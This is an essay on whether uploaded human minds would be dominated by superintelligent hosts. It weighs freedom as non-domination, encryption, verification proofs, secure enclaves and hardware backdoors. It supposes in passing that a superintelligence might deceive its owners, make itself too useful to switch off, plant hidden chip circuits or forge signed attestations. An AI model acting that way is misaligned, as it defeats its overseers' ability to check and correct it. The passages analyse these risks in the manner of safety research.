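Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* treats the theft of minds as a serious danger for emulated people. A thief could put stolen copies to work or question them until one revealed a secret. Moving a 1.6-petabyte copy over a 100-gigabit connection would take about a day and a half, and running it on present hardware would take 20,000 H100s. Few criminals have that many, so the people best able to misuse a stolen mind would be those who already owned large data centres. Theft would become a much wider problem as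 hardware got cheaper.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived while computers are still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. They also think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour developing emulation openly, because they see some reason to think defenders can keep the computers secure.

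Secure computers would protect an emulated person from thieves but not from the owner of the hardware, who already has access. Strong property rights could even make her position worse if someone else owned the machines, because a law that kept intruders from taking them over would also keep her from doing so to protect herself.

### Why greater ability does not end dependence

The argument against premise 4 runs as follows:

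1. The host can pause, slow, copy, read, edit, deceive or delete an emulated person at will.
2. These powers act on the program that produces her thoughts, so they work however clever the thoughts are.
3. She can therefore match the host in capability and still need its consent to go on thinking.
4. If the host is a superintelligence, uploading leaves her dependent on it and may deepen her dependence.

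Step 2 needs a qualification. A very capable guest might find a flaw in the host's software and take control of the machine. But a host as capable as she is could read her plans, pause her while it fixed the flaw, and then erase her memory of finding it. She could conceivably succeed, but she would be at a great disadvantage.

### Freedom as the absence of a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom implies that such dependence matters even if the host never uses its powers. He draws on the Roman idea that a free person is someone without a master. He told Persuasion that the Romans illustrated this with a slave whose master is gentle and kind. The slave can do much as he likes, but only because his master lets him.

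*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to. The worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission. Pettit calls this domination. One agent dominates another by having largely unchecked power to interfere in the choices that matter for living well in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs. Interference includes removing an option, making it more burdensome, or misrepresenting it by deception or manipulation. An agent with this power dominates the victim even if the victim doesn't know about it and the agent is unlikely to use it.

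Most of the host's powers fit Pettit's definition of interference. Deleting someone removes all her options, and giving her false experiences misrepresents them. Editing her desires is a less clear case, because the definition does not mention changing what a person wants. But if lying to her about an option counts as interference, making her dislike it probably should too.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that by this standard nobody could ever be free, because other people could always band together against anyone. Pettit replies that a power someone already has is different from one they might acquire. An emulated woman should worry about a future hacker in proportion to his chance of breaking into the data centre. Her host already has power over her, which gives her a separate reason to object, even if the host is very unlikely to misuse it.

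### Whether people with bodies would be any safer

Biological humans would also live at a superintelligence's mercy. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to them and concludes that even a friendly superintelligence would leave humans in the position of pets with a kind owner. People might therefore think they had little to lose by uploading to gain speed, since they would have a master either way.

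Uploading increases domination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes as a matter of degree, although staying biological would not make anyone independent either. A superintelligence could lie to a biological woman or kill her, but it would have to scan her brain before it could copy her or edit her memories synapse by synapse, whereas an emulated woman has already handed over her scan. Even a superintelligence would probably need months to develop the scanning process. After that, a scan might be much quicker, but the biological woman's friends would probably notice that she had gone.

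Death also limits what a captor can do to a biological prisoner, but if an emulated prisoner died, her captor could restore her to her cell from a backup.

The objection is much more persuasive for someone who is about to die. She would exchange near-certain death for complete dependence, and could reasonably prefer dependence. Uploading might then be a sensible medical decision, but it would not make her independent of AI.

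### Whether a brilliant guest could bargain

An emulated scientist might refuse to share her discoveries unless her host gave her control of her own servers. Scarce workers often win concessions this way, but the host could practise the negotiation on copies of her.

Suppose there is a lowest price she would accept for a discovery, somewhere between nothing and $1 million. The host could offer $500,000 to a copy, delete her, and then offer $250,000 or $750,000 to a second copy, depending on the first one's answer. By halving the range each time, it would need only ten conversations to find her lowest price to within about $1,000. It could also try to persuade her to work for nothing. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 copies agreed would be

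1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

At a speedup of 5, a hundred consecutive one-hour conversations would take 20 hours. The copy who agreed would remember only the argument that convinced her. This method would not work on a woman who would never give in, but the host could edit her instead.

A superintelligent host would probably not need an emulated person's work, because the 20,000 chips she ran on could run more than a thousand AI models instead.

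She might do better by making the host like her. IEET's *Freedom* explains that Pettit discusses Mary Wollstonecraft's description of women who ingratiated themselves with their husbands. A wife might please her husband so well that he never interfered with her, but she would still need his permission to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a slave whose life improves as he learns to read his master's moods, though he is no freer. An emulated person who was very good at managing her host would be in the same position.

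An emulated person would have leverage over the hardware's owner if she controlled something the owner could not get by copying her. However intelligent she was, that leverage would come from people outside. An ally might be able to cut off the owner's electricity, or a treaty might not be binding until the public had heard from her in circumstances the owner did not control.

### Why owning an AI's hardware may not control it

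The people who own the hardware that today's AI runs on can pause, copy, edit and delete it, yet few people think that ownership settles who would control a superintelligence. Sparrow observes that writers generally assume a superintelligence could use its intelligence to defeat human attempts to limit its power. If owning the hardware would not give humans control of an AI, it might not give an AI control of emulated humans either.

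The two cases differ in how well the owner understands the mind running on its hardware. A human owner can switch off an AI at any time but has to know when there is a reason to. The owner can also change any of the numbers that make up the AI, but may not know which changes would make it honest. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) describes the coming superintelligent machines as opaque even to their creators. An AI that understood its owners better than they understood it could tell them what they wanted to hear, or become so useful that they could not bear to switch it off.

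According to Pettit, someone who does not know that he has the means to interfere does not yet have the power to do so. By the same reasoning, an owner who cannot predict what an edit to an emulated person will do has only part of the power to edit.

A superintelligence that hosted an ordinary emulated person would own the hardware and also understand her extremely well, perhaps better than she understood herself. A human host might have less control. If a company ran a greatly enhanced emulated woman, for example, she might end up managing the company. Owning the hardware therefore does not guarantee control, but it would give the host the advantage if the host and the emulated woman understood each other equally well.

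### Whether dependence on a good host is harmless

Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, warned in his 2010 book *Humanity's End* that radically enhancing some people and not others could lead to tyranny. James Hughes, one of four thinkers the book criticized, still thinks it was wrong about people who enhance themselves gradually, but he now thinks its argument applies to superintelligent machines. He restates Agar's point about well-meaning rulers as "benevolence from an incomprehensible power still falls under that power's rule".

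A superintelligent host raises a problem beyond Pettit's complaint. Citizens can live freely under a government if it has to give reasons for what it does and they can stop it when the reasons are bad, but they can't judge reasons they don't understand. If the host edited an emulated woman and called it medical treatment, she might not be able to tell whether the edit had helped her.

Capability parity would partly solve this problem by letting her follow the host's reasoning, but it would not solve Pettit's. She might understand exactly why the host had decided to pause her, think the decision was wrong, and still be unable to prevent it.

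Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that domination by a reliably good superintelligence might not be bad. If it were, he says, people should also hope that God does not exist, since God could interfere in anyone's choices. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people plan to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten them. He thinks a superintelligence that could stop them would be better than one that always had to obey. He also points out that family life could hardly do without parents' power over their children. In his view, people should want as much freedom as they can have while leaving a good agent able to step in when that is right.

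Chomanski reaches a compatible conclusion about his imaginary implant. He thinks it would be permissible to give one person control of it if everyone could be relied on to act justly. In the real world, he thinks, it depends on whether institutions can stop people from abusing that power.

Luck's example is a good reason to give someone the power to stop an attack, but a much weaker reason to let a host copy or rewrite a woman who has attacked nobody. The comparison with parents is also imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a relationship can be valuable as a whole and still improve when it involves less arbitrary power, as family life did when the law gave children rights. Children also grow up, whereas an emulated adult might depend on her host for as long as she existed.

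If a host were certain to remain good, though, many people would think the remaining loss of freedom was small, and someone who cares only about how well her life goes might think she had lost nothing. But it is hard to see how an emulated person could be certain of this. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. A good host with a 1% chance of turning bad each year would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. The emulated person could not treat her continued trust as evidence either, since a host that had turned bad could edit away her doubts.

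### A patient, a tenant and an owner

Few people would call a surgeon the master of an anaesthetised patient, even though the patient cannot object and the surgeon could easily kill her. She chose the operation, it lasts a few hours, and the surgeon has to answer to the hospital and the courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of Pettit's in which Andrea hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over her, but he has to use it as she instructed.

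A patient under anaesthetic normally wakes when the drug wears off, but an emulated woman who asked her host to pause her for the night would stay paused until someone restarted her. Her position would be like the patient's only if somebody could make the host restart her in the morning. Agreeing to be uploaded also differs from agreeing to an operation because the dependence has no end date. Chomanski makes a similar comparison with air passengers, who choose to trust a pilot with their lives for a few hours at a time.

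An emulated person who rents server space is better protected if she can move to another provider. Chomanski adapts a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something that only the other can provide and the other is free to withhold it. Each additional independent provider makes her less vulnerable. Chomanski therefore suggests that agencies could compete to protect emulated people, who would take their money elsewhere if an agency treated them badly.

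But an emulated person who changed hosts would have to rely on the old host to send her data to the new one and then erase its own copy, and she might never know whether the copy was gone. Competition between hosts would also protect her much less if they all let the same superintelligence manage their data centres.

An emulated person would also have to keep paying for computing power. In Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, emulated people buy it on a world market, and the poor run more slowly than the rich. On present hardware, slowing down would save little money, so a poor emulated person would have to stop for part of the day instead. If she could barely afford to run all day when an H100 cost $2 an hour, she could afford only about 16 hours a day at the November 2026 price of $2.95. The host would pause her for the other eight simply because she had not paid.

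An emulated person who owned the data centre would be in the best position of the three. No landlord could evict her, and she could choose who had access to the machines. But she could not inspect them in person, so she would depend on technicians or robots to carry out her instructions and report truthfully. If she hired a superintelligence because it ran the centre better than any human could, it would become her host even though she still owned the centre. Ownership would protect her only as far as she could make the people and machines running the centre obey her, which might also require encryption and legal protection.

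If she did control the centre, owning the hardware could remove most of the dependence that uploading had added. A superintelligence elsewhere could still cut off her electricity or bomb the building, but it could do the same to a biological woman in her house.

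## Whether encryption, verification or ownership can limit that control

An emulated person who runs on someone else's machines needs three kinds of protection. Confidentiality means the host cannot read her mind. Integrity means it cannot alter her mind or falsify the signals that reach her senses. Availability means it cannot pause, slow or delete her. One protection does not guarantee the others. For example, a host that cannot read her mind may still be able to delete it.

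### Computing on encrypted data

Ordinary encryption protects stored data, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data before using them. With fully homomorphic encryption, the computer works directly on encrypted data and produces an encrypted answer that only the holder of the secret key can read. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada compares this to a locked box with built-in gloves. Anyone can use the gloves to handle the contents without seeing them, but only the key holder can open the box.

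A toy version works with whole numbers. The key is a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, which is a 0 or a 1, its owner calculates

ciphertext = 101 × (a random number) + 2 × (a small random number) + bit

To decrypt it, she divides by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0. Two encryptions of 1 might be

101 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 714
101 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 510

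A host that doesn't know the key can add these to get 1,224 or multiply them to get 364,140. Dividing by 101 leaves remainders of 12 and 35, so the sum decrypts to 0 and the product to 1. Both are correct for single bits, where 1 + 1 gives 0 with the carry dropped. Programmers can build any computation out of these two operations, so in principle a host could run a whole brain without learning what it was thinking. (With numbers this small the host could guess the key, so real schemes use enormous ones.)

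The remainder grows with each multiplication. If the host multiplies the product by 510 again, the remainder should be 175. That is more than 101, so the division leaves 74, which is even instead of odd, and the answer is wrong. Before the remainder gets too large, the host has to run a procedure called bootstrapping, which shrinks it without revealing the bit. Bootstrapping is very slow and accounts for much of the computing time.

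### Five and a half years to live one day

In *Cerium* (2025), Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues ran a small language model, Llama3-8B, on encrypted text. On one Nvidia B200 chip, the model took 241 seconds to process a short prompt and produce the first token, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it took without encryption. On ordinary processors, the slowdown is more than 100,000-fold, according to *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (2025).

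Suppose an encrypted emulation ran 10,000 times slower than an unencrypted one. A person who would otherwise run at five times human speed would run at 1/2,000 of human speed. She would need 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to live one day. If a government gave her a week to study an AI's plan, she would experience it as about five minutes. If she ran on 20,000 H100s at a total of $40,000 an hour, each day she experienced would cost $1.9 billion. Making up the lost speed with more chips would take 200 million H100s, over four times the world's AI compute in July 2026, even if the work divided perfectly among them.

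The real slowdown would probably be worse. In Jayashankar and colleagues' system, the host holds the model's weights unencrypted, and only the user's text is secret. An emulated person would want to hide her synapses, which are the equivalent of those weights. Encoding Llama3-8B's weights for the encrypted calculation expanded them to 112 terabytes. The team compressed this to about 1 terabyte by exploiting repeated patterns, but properly encrypted synapses would have no such patterns.

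An encrypted emulation also couldn't use the event-driven shortcut of ignoring a synapse until a spike arrives, because a host that could tell which synapses to ignore would know which neurons had fired. If losing this shortcut made the emulation another 10 to 50 times slower, emulating one day would take 55 to 274 years.

*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) addresses the same problem on a much smaller scale. The server chooses each token (a word or part of a word) while the choice stays encrypted, so it has to process the whole vocabulary every time. It then adds the encrypted token to the next input. An emulation would need a similar loop from each brain state to the next. Each token from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, took 544 seconds on one H100, and at some steps the encrypted model chose a different token from the original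 because its arithmetic was approximate. An emulation goes through 10,000 steps for every second of brain time, so it would have many more chances to diverge from the original.

Better hardware would reduce the slowdown. *Rosemary* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does some of the work inside the storage devices. It runs encrypted programs about 186 times faster than existing software on ordinary processors and graphics chips, but only 3.7 times faster than earlier specialised designs. Jayashankar and colleagues' software, running on eight B200s, is within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest specialised design they considered. If the gains of 4.4 and 3.7 multiplied, the slowdown would fall from 12,000 to about 740, and an emulated person would need about five months to live a day.

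For now, homomorphic encryption is too slow to be of much use to anyone trying to keep up with AI. It might suit someone who needed to answer one short question in complete privacy and could wait years to do so.

### Who holds the key

The post *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes a hypothetical case in which someone receives an encrypted brain state, computes a year of its activity and returns the result for decryption. To talk to anyone during that year, the emulated person would need a helper to encrypt what she sees and hears and decrypt what she says. Encryption and decryption take far less computing than running her brain, so a modest computer that the helper controls would be enough.

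The helper could also read her whole mind by getting her encrypted state from the host and decrypting it. She could reduce this risk by splitting the key among five trustees so that any three could reconstruct it but any two would learn nothing. But the trustees would have to take part whenever she spoke, or give the working key to a machine they all trusted.

A person emulated under homomorphic encryption could not decrypt her own output. Even if she remembered the key, everything she said would leave the computer encrypted. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, an essay on LessWrong's mirror site, argues that an encrypted emulation is probably conscious when the key is on the desk beside it, since decrypting the output gives the same results as a conscious computation. Moving the key a centimetre or a light year away should not change that, and neither should destroying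 it. If this is right, losing the only key could leave someone alive in a computer with no way for anyone to reach her.

Encryption would greatly improve an emulated person's bargaining position. The host could still copy her, but it couldn't use the copies to rehearse a negotiation because it couldn't read their answers. However, negotiating with the host would create a new risk, because she would be sending it decrypted results. Kanpak and Unat's security argument assumes that the user never sends such results back to the server, since an attacker may be able to use them to work out the key in approximate schemes like theirs. She would need a scheme designed to stay secure even when decrypted results are shared.

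### Whether the encryption would last

Nobody has proved that homomorphic encryption is unbreakable. Current schemes are secure only if it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a method, found with AI, that could let a quantum computer solve some of these problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible.

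The attack is not practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, calls its scale "galactic" when applied to current encryption standards. The attack affects only lattices with a special algebraic structure, and its advantage appears as that structure gets larger. Ryan (2026) says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards use structures of size 256 to 1,024, which are far too small for the attack to help. Kanpak and Unat's homomorphic scheme uses 65,536. That may also be too small, but CIRG's estimates of the attack's scale are for the standards, so they don't settle the question for homomorphic encryption.

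*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) reports that AI companies have also privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though US authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, welcomes such discoveries because they let designers replace weak schemes with stronger ones.

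This works well for future messages but poorly for a mind that someone has already handed over. The host could keep the encrypted file, and if it found a way to break the encryption thirty years later, it could read and run the person as she was when she uploaded. The new attack does not affect lattices without the special structure, but using them would make a very slow method even slower.

### Proving that nobody changed the calculation

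Jayashankar and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption alone does not guarantee integrity. In the toy example, if the host adds 1 to 714, the remainder becomes 8, which is even, so the encrypted bit changes from 1 to 0. The host can make this change without knowing the bit's value. Blind changes to an encrypted brain would be more likely to injure the person than to persuade her, but the host could also erase a week of her memories by restarting her from an earlier encrypted state.

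Friends outside could detect such changes if the host had to prove that it ran her correctly. Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. For example, multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables of numbers takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check the answer, a verifier picks a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two original tables in turn and separately by the claimed answer, and compares the results. This takes about 3 million multiplications. A wrong answer passes each check at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 checks is less than one in a million.

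Modern proof systems extend this idea to whole programs. An emulated woman's friends would keep a fingerprint of her last state, a short number that would change if anyone altered a single synapse. The host would compute her next state and send her friends that state's fingerprint and a proof that it followed from the previous state and the agreed inputs.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built such a system for language models with about 30 billion parameters. Producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the original calculation, while checking one took 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. If an emulation had the same overhead and the same chips ran it and produced the proofs, a person who would otherwise run at five times human speed would take eight to ten days to live through one day. To keep her running at full speed, the host would need another 820,000 to 1 million H100s to produce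 the proofs.

The proofs also require exact arithmetic, so Solberg had to rewrite each model to use only whole numbers. One rewritten model chose the same next token as the original only 86% of the time. Modellers would have to show that rewriting an emulation changed it by less than the brain's own noise. Each proof also reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak its weights. An emulated person would need proofs that hide her synapses, just as the proofs in a rival system from Anthropic hide a model's weights.

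Her friends could save money by asking for proofs of only 1% of the seconds, chosen at random after the host had sent a fingerprint of every state. The proofs would then cost about half as much as running her. These checks would probably catch repeated tampering, but they would miss a permanent change made in a single second 99% of the time, because every later second would follow correctly from her altered state.

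Another way to reduce the computation needed for verification is to check only part of each calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that records the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network. The faster method would be good at catching a host that had swapped in a cheaper model, but it might well miss a change to a few thousand synapses that affect how much an emulated person trusts AI.

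Even a complete proof shows only that her brain responded correctly to its inputs, not that the inputs were true. If the host showed her a forged newspaper, the proof would still be valid. To prevent forged messages, her friends would have to sign what they sent her, and the program would have to reject unsigned messages. A proof also cannot show that the host isn't running another copy elsewhere. Her friends have to check the proof, because the host controls what she sees.

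Combining proofs with homomorphic encryption would protect both confidentiality and integrity. But if the two overheads multiplied, one day of an emulated person's life would take more than 200 years to compute.

### Secure enclaves and the chip's maker

A secure enclave is an area of a chip designed to keep out everyone, including the machine's owner. Data stay encrypted in memory, and the chip decrypts them only inside the enclave. The chip can also use a secret key that its maker installed to sign a statement describing the program it is running. A friend could check the signature remotely and conclude that the host was running the agreed emulation.

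Running a computation in a hardware enclave is much faster than using the mathematical methods because the chip does ordinary arithmetic. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that putting the first layer of two language models in an Intel enclave added 29% and 38% to their running time. A 38% overhead would reduce an emulated person's speedup from 5 to about 3.6. This is only a rough guide, since the first layer is a small part of a model and the whole emulation would need protection.

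An enclave might be the best available protection against a careless company or a dishonest employee. But people with physical access to the machines have already defeated existing enclaves, and a host always has physical access. Trusting the signature also requires trusting the chip's maker. If a superintelligence made the chip, it could keep a copy of the secret key and sign whatever it liked, so the friend could receive a validly signed statement from the party she was trying to check.

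### Inspecting hardware built by something smarter

Inspecting the machines before running any emulations on them would not solve this. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained part of the difficulty in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns readable source code into machine instructions. Thompson described one that secretly added a back door whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. It also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself, and inserted the same behaviour into that version. The back door would therefore survive even if someone removed every suspicious line from the source code.

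One remedy is to compile the same source code with a second, independent compiler and compare the results. This works if the adversary has never altered the second compiler, but people who let a superintelligence rewrite all their software might no longer have an unaltered compiler.

Chips are harder to check. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and an inspector would have to take the chip apart layer by layer to see them all. Because this would destroy the chip, she could only confirm that one chip had no hidden circuits and would have to assume the others matched it. Testing a chip from outside is unlikely to find a hidden circuit that responds only to one secret 128-bit number, since trying every possible number would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second.

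Inspectors also tend to look for tricks they can imagine, and a superintelligence might design a chip in which many parts served two purposes, one of which no human engineer would recognise. Asking it to explain the design would mean relying on its honesty again. It would be safer to have people design a simple chip and let the AI only manufacture it, but inspectors would still have to check that the chip matched the design.

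### Keeping chips that people made

People could avoid the problem by running emulations on chips made before superintelligence existed. The AI chips deployed by July 2026 would be enough to emulate about 2,200 people. The owners would have to guard the chips, because an AI that could reach the hardware might replace some of it or alter its software. Disconnecting the chips from outside networks would help, though the emulated people would still need some way to communicate.

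Chips also wear out. If 5% failed every year, only 36% would still work after 20 years, so someone who wanted 20,000 working chips at the end would have to store about 56,000 at the start. If memory bandwidth kept growing 1.6-fold every two years, new chips would have about 110 times as much of it after 20 years. The emulated person might still be safe on her old chips, but she would think at 2026 speeds while the AI ran on newer hardware, which would defeat the purpose if she had uploaded to keep up.

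### Running on rival hosts

Three rival hosts could protect an emulated person from tampering by running the same emulation from the same state with the same inputs, and comparing fingerprints of the result after every simulated second. If one fingerprint differed, the person's friends could replay that second and find out who had changed something. This needs three times the hardware, compared with 41 to 50 times for cryptographic proofs. As Solberg notes of such schemes, it works only if the computation gives exactly the same result every time and at least one party is honest. The emulation's random noise would therefore have to come from a shared list of numbers.

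Running an emulated person on three hosts makes her easier to keep alive, because two can keep running her if one switches her off. But it also makes her less private, because each host can read her data. If each host had an independent 10% chance of abusing that access, the chance that at least one would abuse it would be about 27%.

The hosts could instead divide the calculation so that none of them saw her whole mind. This technique, secure multiparty computation, keeps her mind private as long as the hosts don't collude, but they have to exchange messages constantly. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If the hosts were that far apart and exchanged one message for each 0.1-millisecond step of the emulation, she would run at a fiftieth of human speed at best, and real protocols would need many messages per step.

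Backups are easier to protect because nobody has to compute with them. Friends could store backups with five hosts for about $160,000 a month. Ordinary encryption takes little time and would prevent any host from secretly running one. This is probably the most useful thing encryption can do for her at present. The backups protect her from permanent loss, but she cannot think or act until someone starts her again.

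### What legal ownership adds

Laws could let an emulated person own her data and the machines she runs on. Ownership would not slow her down, and in principle a court could forbid a host to read or alter her and order it to keep her running. She would first need the legal right to own property, or human trustees to own it for her. The threat of a lawsuit might restrain a company, but it would restrain a superintelligence only if someone could enforce the judgment.

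The table compares the measures. Most of the costs are rough estimates based on language models, because nobody has tried any of them on an emulated person.

| Measure | What it protects | Cost | Whom she must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Confidentiality | About 10,000 times slower, probably more | The key holder, and the strength of the encryption |
| Proofs of computation | Integrity, by detecting changes | 41–50 times the original computing | Whoever checks the proofs and supplies her inputs |
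| Secure enclave | Confidentiality and integrity | Perhaps 30–40% slower | The chip's maker and everyone who can reach the chip |
| Older chips made by people | Confidentiality and integrity | Falling behind newer machines | The original makers and the guards |
| Three rival hosts | Integrity and availability | Three times the hardware, and less privacy | The hosts not to collude |
| Encrypted backups | Survival, but not continued life | About $160,000 a month for five | At least one host, and enough holders of the key |
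| Legal ownership | All three, if someone enforces it | Little | Courts and police |

### The off switch

Encryption cannot stop a host from switching off the machine that runs an emulated person, because an encrypted program needs power like any other. Her friends could tell from a missing proof that something was wrong, perhaps within seconds. They could also use a clock outside the data centre to detect whether the host was running her slowly, but neither check would let them restart her.

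Whether an emulated representative stays available depends on who controls the building, the electricity and the supply of chips. At 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s use 14 megawatts, not counting cooling, which a small power station could supply. Running them on batteries for a day would take about 340 megawatt-hours of storage. A town or a small country could afford to keep its representative running on its own power, in a building guarded by its own people.

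Replacing the chips would be harder. If 5% failed each year, she would need about 1,000 new ones annually. Making even that few advanced chips takes a factory with specialised machines and materials from many countries. People would have to keep control of that whole supply chain, although the superintelligence could probably run most of it more cheaply.

Living people would have more leverage if they also controlled things the superintelligence needed. They could threaten to cut off its electricity or stop making its chips if it paused or altered an emulated person. The threat might not be credible if hospitals and water systems depended on the same AI, and it would weaken as the AI acquired its own power stations, factories and robots. The best time to agree on protections for emulated people would therefore be while the AI still depended on human workers, but on current forecasts that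 period may end long before anyone is emulated.

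## Whether emulated people would need a stronger AI to keep order

Even if emulated people own their computers, control their own electricity and keep every AI out of the building, some of them may become much more capable than the rest. In *3. Uploading* (2023), Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety, argues that only a superintelligence could then keep the peace. If he is right, people who uploaded to avoid depending on a superintelligence would still need one to protect them from each other.

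### Dearnaley's argument

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People do not reliably treat one another well.
2. Emulation would let some people become far more capable than others.
3. Ordinary law cannot restrain someone far more capable than the people who enforce it.
4. Emulated people could therefore live together safely only under an aligned AI that was smarter than all of them.

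He uses "aligned" to mean more selfless than even very good parents are. An aligned agent would want only what was best for the people it served, and would preserve itself only to go on helping them.

As evidence for the first premise, Dearnaley points out that people have always needed locks and police, and that very few autocrats have served their subjects well. The premise is easy to accept because a few bad people are enough to cause trouble. If 2% of people would abuse great power, a project that emulated 100 randomly chosen people would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^100).

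For the second, he imagines someone who uploads early and raises her IQ to 1,000, then finds that someone with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. (IQ scores that high have no clear meaning, but the point doesn't depend on them.) Torture, thought police and mind control would work better in a virtual world than in a physical one. Dearnaley doesn't think a virtual palace would satisfy the winner, because dictators also want obedience and admiration. They rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies.

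Present hardware is far from allowing such differences. Someone who controlled 1% of the world's AI chips could run 22 emulations at a speedup of 5, which would do the work of about 460 people, and a government could hire more police than that. The premise becomes much stronger if people learn to enlarge emulated minds, which they would probably have to do to match a superintelligence. Dearnaley's warning therefore deserves more weight the better emulation works as a route to parity.

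The third premise is based on the limits of present law enforcement. Police deal only with people of ordinary ability, yet in most places they solve few crimes less serious than murder. Dearnaley thinks a society might cope with a two- or threefold difference in intelligence. Beyond that, he wants an AI legal system at least twice as smart as the smartest emulated person. He concludes that AI should be aligned before people are uploaded, contrary to those who hope uploading will solve AI alignment. He considers uploading without aligned AI more likely to end in disaster than AI without uploading.

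### Whether emulated people are already aligned

Others think emulated people would be safe because they would be human. When Andregg announced Eon's virtual fly, he wrote that an upload would be "most importantly aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". Eon's *Upload the Human*, a promotional web page, calls a digital human "aligned by definition".

This is true only in the sense that a faithful copy has the values of the person it copies. An emulation of a thief would want to steal. An emulation of Stalin would be perfectly aligned with Stalin, but everyone else would still have reason to fear it.

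In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) expects emulated people to keep their basic human values, faults included, though their circumstances might change some of their other values. For example, an ordinary wish to survive might lead them to care more about emulations than biological people do. He thinks the risks may still be smaller than with an AI designed from scratch, so his first maxim is to start with human-based AI if possible.

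Chalmers and Dearnaley can both be right, because they compare emulated people with different things. An AI that valued science but was indifferent to humans might let them die out, whereas an emulated tyrant would probably want subjects and might love his children. Dearnaley accepts that most people are less dangerous than a machine that cares only about paperclips, because they have a conscience and a sense of fairness. Human values therefore offer some protection against extinction but much less against tyranny, and they also include spite, which an indifferent machine would lack.

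Good character is also hard to judge in advance. A woman may have behaved well for forty years among neighbours who could object and police who could arrest her, but that is little evidence of what she would do if nobody could stop her. The sceptical memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. It adds that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have tested the model far more thoroughly. The first advantage might not last, since researchers could inspect an emulation's neurons just as fully, though they would have had less practice at interpreting them.

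An imperfect emulation might not keep human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that developers may use machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model. The result might behave like the person for 30 seconds, then gradually become something else as it learned in ways no human does. The essay still says a true emulation would be worth the risk if the alternative were unaligned AI.

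### Why law may not need a superior

Hanson thinks people worry too much about what powerful beings value. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among advanced robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree cares whether the inhabitants will respect her property, not whether they share her opinions.

Chalmers replies that an AI much more powerful than humans would have little reason to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay written partly in response to Hanson, explains how law might still work as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. The group has to be stronger than any criminal or conspiracy, but no single police officer does. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without being reported. The recruits also have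 a reason to refuse, because one successful robbery makes the next easier, and they might be its victims.

Money, chips and soldiers roughly add up, so if power consisted only of these, eleven people at 1,000 each could overpower Dearnaley's tyrant at 10,000. But insight does not add up this way. A thousand chimpanzees could not write a contract any better than one could. A coalition could therefore probably restrain someone who only had more copies or thought faster, but it might fail against someone who understood things none of its members could. Dearnaley's third premise is too strong as a general claim, though it may well be true of greatly enlarged minds.

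The coalition would also have to act early. Suppose one group held a tenth of the world's computing power and doubled its holdings each year relative to everyone else's. It would have more than everyone else combined in just over three years.

### Equal limits on speed and copies

The simplest option Dearnaley considers for preventing such differences is to ban most of the advantages of being digital, perhaps with an exception for backups. Alternatively, people could use those advantages if they gave up their mental privacy, agreed to changes that made them more aligned, or accepted close supervision by an AI.

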